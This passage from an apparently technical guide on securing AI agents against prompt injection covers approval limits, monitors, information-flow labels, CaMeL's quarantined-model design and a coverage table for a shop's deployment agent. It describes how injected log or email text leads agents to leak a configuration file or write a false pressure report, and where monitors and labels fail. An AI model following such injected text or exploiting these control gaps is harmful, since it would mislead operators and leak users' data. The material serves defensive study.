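Asking a person to approve severe actions added no protection, because the monitor had already blocked every unauthorized severe action. Human review helped only with less severe actions that the monitor had allowed in sessions the harness had marked as tainted by untrusted content. This review required 0.57 approval requests per legitimate task and lowered the task completion rate by less than one percentage point.

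The simulation also shows a danger of weakening one control because another covers the same actions. With the hardened argument checks in place, the researchers could reduce the reviewer's work by requiring approval only for the most severe actions, as long as taint tracking caught the rest. When they switched taint tracking off, the share of attacks that led to severe actions rose from 1.7% to 7.7%. A team that removes approval prompts because another control covers those actions should therefore check what happens if that control fails.

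### Repeated requests and a fixed limit

Without a monitor, the simulated reviewer failed mainly because the attacker could keep asking. Let m be the chance that a reviewer misses a bad request, and n the number of bad requests. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one request gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a reviewer misses 10% of bad requests and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one bad request gets through is 27.1% for three requests and 92.8% for 25. Real misses aren't independent, because someone who has just refused a request may recognise it the next time, but may also get tired or assume that a persistent agent needs the permission.

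The harness can keep n small by denying every request in a task after a fixed number. A person or a reviewer model still judges the requests within the limit, but the limit is a deterministic rule. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated several limits for the reviewer without a monitor.

| Approval requests allowed per task | Attacks with a severe action | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
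| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

A limit of one request reduced completed legitimate work by about four percentage points, since a task with two actions that need approval can't finish. A limit of two caused almost no reduction but let through more than twice as many severe attacks as a limit of one. With the strictest monitor, no severe action succeeded with or without a limit, and a limit of one reduced legitimate work by only half a percentage point.

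These figures assume the 90% reviewer. A reviewer who misses 86% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, would usually approve even a single dangerous request. The limit also has to persist across restarts, because otherwise an agent that can open a new session could get a new allowance. Claude Code and OpenClaw already count refusals by their reviewer models, but after several refusals they ask a person, which gives the attacker a second reviewer to try. A team that adopts a limit should make the harness stop the task when the limit is reached.

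### Following data with labels

A taint mark on a session is the simplest kind of *information-flow control*, in which the harness records where data came from and restricts where it may go. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps:

1. Label each piece of data by whether its source is trusted and who may read it.
2. Give anything derived from the data the strictest combination of those labels.
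3. Check the labels before each tool call, then allow it, block it or ask a person.

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is, and only people who could read every input may read the result. In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. The agent then drafts a reply to Marco. The readers of the draft are

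{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the harness doesn't send it to Marco without asking. Nobody attacked the agent, and the rule doesn't need to know whether the draft actually contains a figure.

In the shop, such labels would stop the configuration file from reaching the stranger even if the agent followed the sentence in the log, because the stranger isn't among the file's readers. However, GitHub's server for agents labels files from private repositories as private and trusted, so if the shop's log were in one, it would be labeled trusted despite containing a stranger's text. It is safer to label text by who could have written it than by where it is stored.

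Forgetting to label a tool is a similar risk. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) presents an implementation of FIDES that treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, though Microsoft is considering a stricter default. The implementation can also turn a blocked call into an approval request, which in effect changes a deny rule into an ask rule. An owner who needs a firm boundary should leave that option off.

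### Labels that spread too far

Once an untrusted issue or log enters the model's context, FIDES treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless someone explicitly drops it. This is called *label creep*, and after a few steps it may cause the harness to block harmless work.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents that pass data to each other, without running a language model, and measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. With five agents and four sensitive calls in a task of 20, routing everything through a central coordinator raised this share by about five percentage points over an ideal layout. Direct links between agents lowered the share, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents. Using more agents also lowered it, but the number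 of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

No layout prevented label creep, partly because the simulation had no way to remove a label. The result still supports using *declassification*, a controlled step that removes a label once someone has established that it no longer applies. The shop's developer does this by checking the diagnosis before giving it to a fresh session.

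Labelling single items instead of the whole session avoids some of the false blocks, but the harness has to know which sources influenced each item. *AgentKernel* (2026) accepts that text written to obscure its origin may get too weak a label, and relies on a separate limit on execution as a backstop. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) warns that a value loses its label once it passes through the model's conversation, because the model's output doesn't record where each word came from.

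Tests of the tracking itself show both missed influence and false alarms. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with the paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint. In 40 scenarios where one piece of content influenced the agent's actions indirectly, FIDES missed 23 and NeuroTaint missed 3. In 140 scenarios where no influence spread, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised 1. But NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where several sources covered the same topic, while FIDES did so in 9. NeuroTaint's developers chose the comparison, so an independent test would be more informative.

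Labels are harder to track when an agent has a shell, because a script can copy a secret into a new file without the harness detecting it. *ActPlane* (2026) tracks labels in the operating system as processes start, read, write and connect to the network, so the new file gets the old file's label. Because these labels are never removed during a session, this approach also suffers from label creep.

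### CaMeL's separate planner

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns values. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and records each value's sources and permitted readers. It checks each tool call against a policy before making it.

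If the developer asked for an emailed explanation of the failure, the plan might be:

1. `log = read("deploy.log")`
2. `cause = quarantined_model("Why did the deployment fail?", log)`
3. `send_email("dev@shop.example", cause)`

The stranger's sentence reaches only the quarantined model. It could make `cause` false, but it can't add a second email or change the recipient, because the privileged model fixed both before the quarantined model read the log. If a plan takes a recipient from untrusted text, the policy can refuse the call.

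The drawback is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing what the tools return. It needs an exact description of each tool's output in advance. It also can't handle a task whose steps are in the untrusted material, such as the to-dos in Alice's email that Progent's example allows. Debugging the shop is also a poor fit, because each step depends on what the last one revealed.

Aljumaily and colleagues cite an original result in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later reported a larger loss on professional tasks given to groups of agents in which one delegates to the others. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss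 may keep shrinking as models get better at planning, but it was still substantial for the strongest models tested.

The same paper shows that protecting every agent separately doesn't protect the group. One agent can correctly treat a database entry as untrusted and then include it in a message to another agent, which takes the whole message as its user's instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels on the data. On a benchmark derived from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with the separate channels. Adding the channels lowered completion on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average. Two older models accounted for most of the 12.9% average, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The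 attacks weren't adapted to GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't prove that it is immune.

An agent following a fixed plan can also take a wrong branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a plan has to anticipate pop-ups and failed clicks. The adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. False content on the screen couldn't add an action to the plan, but it could lead the agent down a wrong branch that the plan already contained. For example, the agent could click an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice.

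*CaMeLoT* adds a check of the entire plan before any tool runs. For example, a team could require every path through the plan to run the tests before deploying. If a path doesn't, the checker returns it as a counterexample, and the privileged model can repair the plan. This catches the problem before the agent is partway through the job, but the check can reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

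Most of this work is still experimental. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* claims that no mainstream agent harness has adopted CaMeL or the older pattern of two separate models. But Microsoft's Agent Framework has included experimental support for labels and a quarantined model since May 2026. Microsoft also describes an experimental option in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, that tracks labels but doesn't yet cover all tools. A team that needs protection today can use the session-level rules, but will probably have to label its own tools and deal with false blocks.

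### Harm within permitted actions

In the real-model runs, every attack that passed the strictest monitor came from one task. The user had asked for a status report on a pressure reading, and the injected text told the agent to write something false in it. The monitor did not block this because writing the report was permitted. If the 156 episodes were spread evenly across tasks, each task had 12, and the larger model wrote the false report in all 12 episodes of this one. The monitor therefore gave no protection on this task, even though the overall attack success rate was only 7.7%.

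In the simulation, the fully compromised model could also send a permitted email containing a harmful link. Aljumaily and colleagues rate the average remaining harm at only 0.69 out of 10, but the score depends on the tool used and not the content, so a false report scores 3 whatever it is about. In a plant where an operator relies on the reading, a false report of normal pressure could be among the worst outcomes.

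More argument checks can't solve this, because the arguments are valid. A program can sometimes check the content against an independent source, for instance by reading the pressure from the sensor and inserting that reading into the report. If there is no such source, the system can at least use a taint mark to send the report and its source material to a person. That person needs to know enough to notice the error, and may have to repeat much of the agent's work if the report is long.

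The shop has the same weakness. The log could mislead the agent into putting a plausible but wrong value in `staging.conf`. The write is permitted, and even an approval correctly bound to its effect would then allow the mistake to be deployed.

### A coverage check for the shop

Several controls can still leave a gap if they all guard the same route to an unwanted effect. To find gaps, the developer can list every route to each effect they want to prevent, then name a control for each route. For example, a session might have read, write and shell tools, rules that deny actions on production and ask for approval before actions on staging, and a sandbox that can reach only the staging server.

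| Effect to prevent | Route | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Production changes | The agent runs `./deploy.sh production` | Deny rule |
| | The agent edits `deploy.sh` | Write rule, and a hash of the script |
| | `staging.conf` points to production | No production login in the sandbox, and a network limit |
| | A scheduled job or new session deploys | Remove those tools |
| The configuration file leaves the company | Email | Remove the mail tool |
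| | A network connection from the shell | Network limit |
| | The agent copies the file into the site, and a deployment publishes it | Write rule |
| Staging changes during the colleague's test | The agent deploys without asking | Ask rule |
| | The script or image changes after approval | Hash of the script, and a pinned image |
| | The developer forgets the test | A prompt that shows who last used staging |
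| Staging's database loses data | An approved script deletes it | A database login without permission to delete |
| The controls change | The agent edits the policy or approval record | Store both where the agent can't write |
| | Someone uses an override | Turn it off, or limit who may use it |
| The developer acts on a false diagnosis | The log misleads the agent | The developer checks the diagnosis |

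The last row has no control in code, and the prompt about the colleague's test works only if the developer reads it. The permitted connection to staging could also carry the configuration file, so the developer should keep that file out of the sandbox unless the deployment needs it.

Code can run before the agent proposes anything, when the rules for tool calls don't yet apply. Hossen cites a report that in two coding agents, a project's own settings could run code as soon as the user trusted the project, before the first approval prompt. The developer can guard against this by opening unfamiliar projects in a container or virtual machine that holds no logins.

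The developer should then test each route with a harmless version, such as an attempted deployment to a dummy server named `production`. OpenClaw's `openclaw sandbox explain` command shows whether a session is in a sandbox and which tools the sandbox allows. OpenClaw's permanent audit record lists blocked calls but not the rule that matched, so the developer has to find the rule in the ordinary logs. A refusal from an unexpected layer is worth investigating, because the intended control may never have applied. The developer also has to repeat the check whenever someone adds a tool, since the new tool may open another route to an effect that the old table covered.
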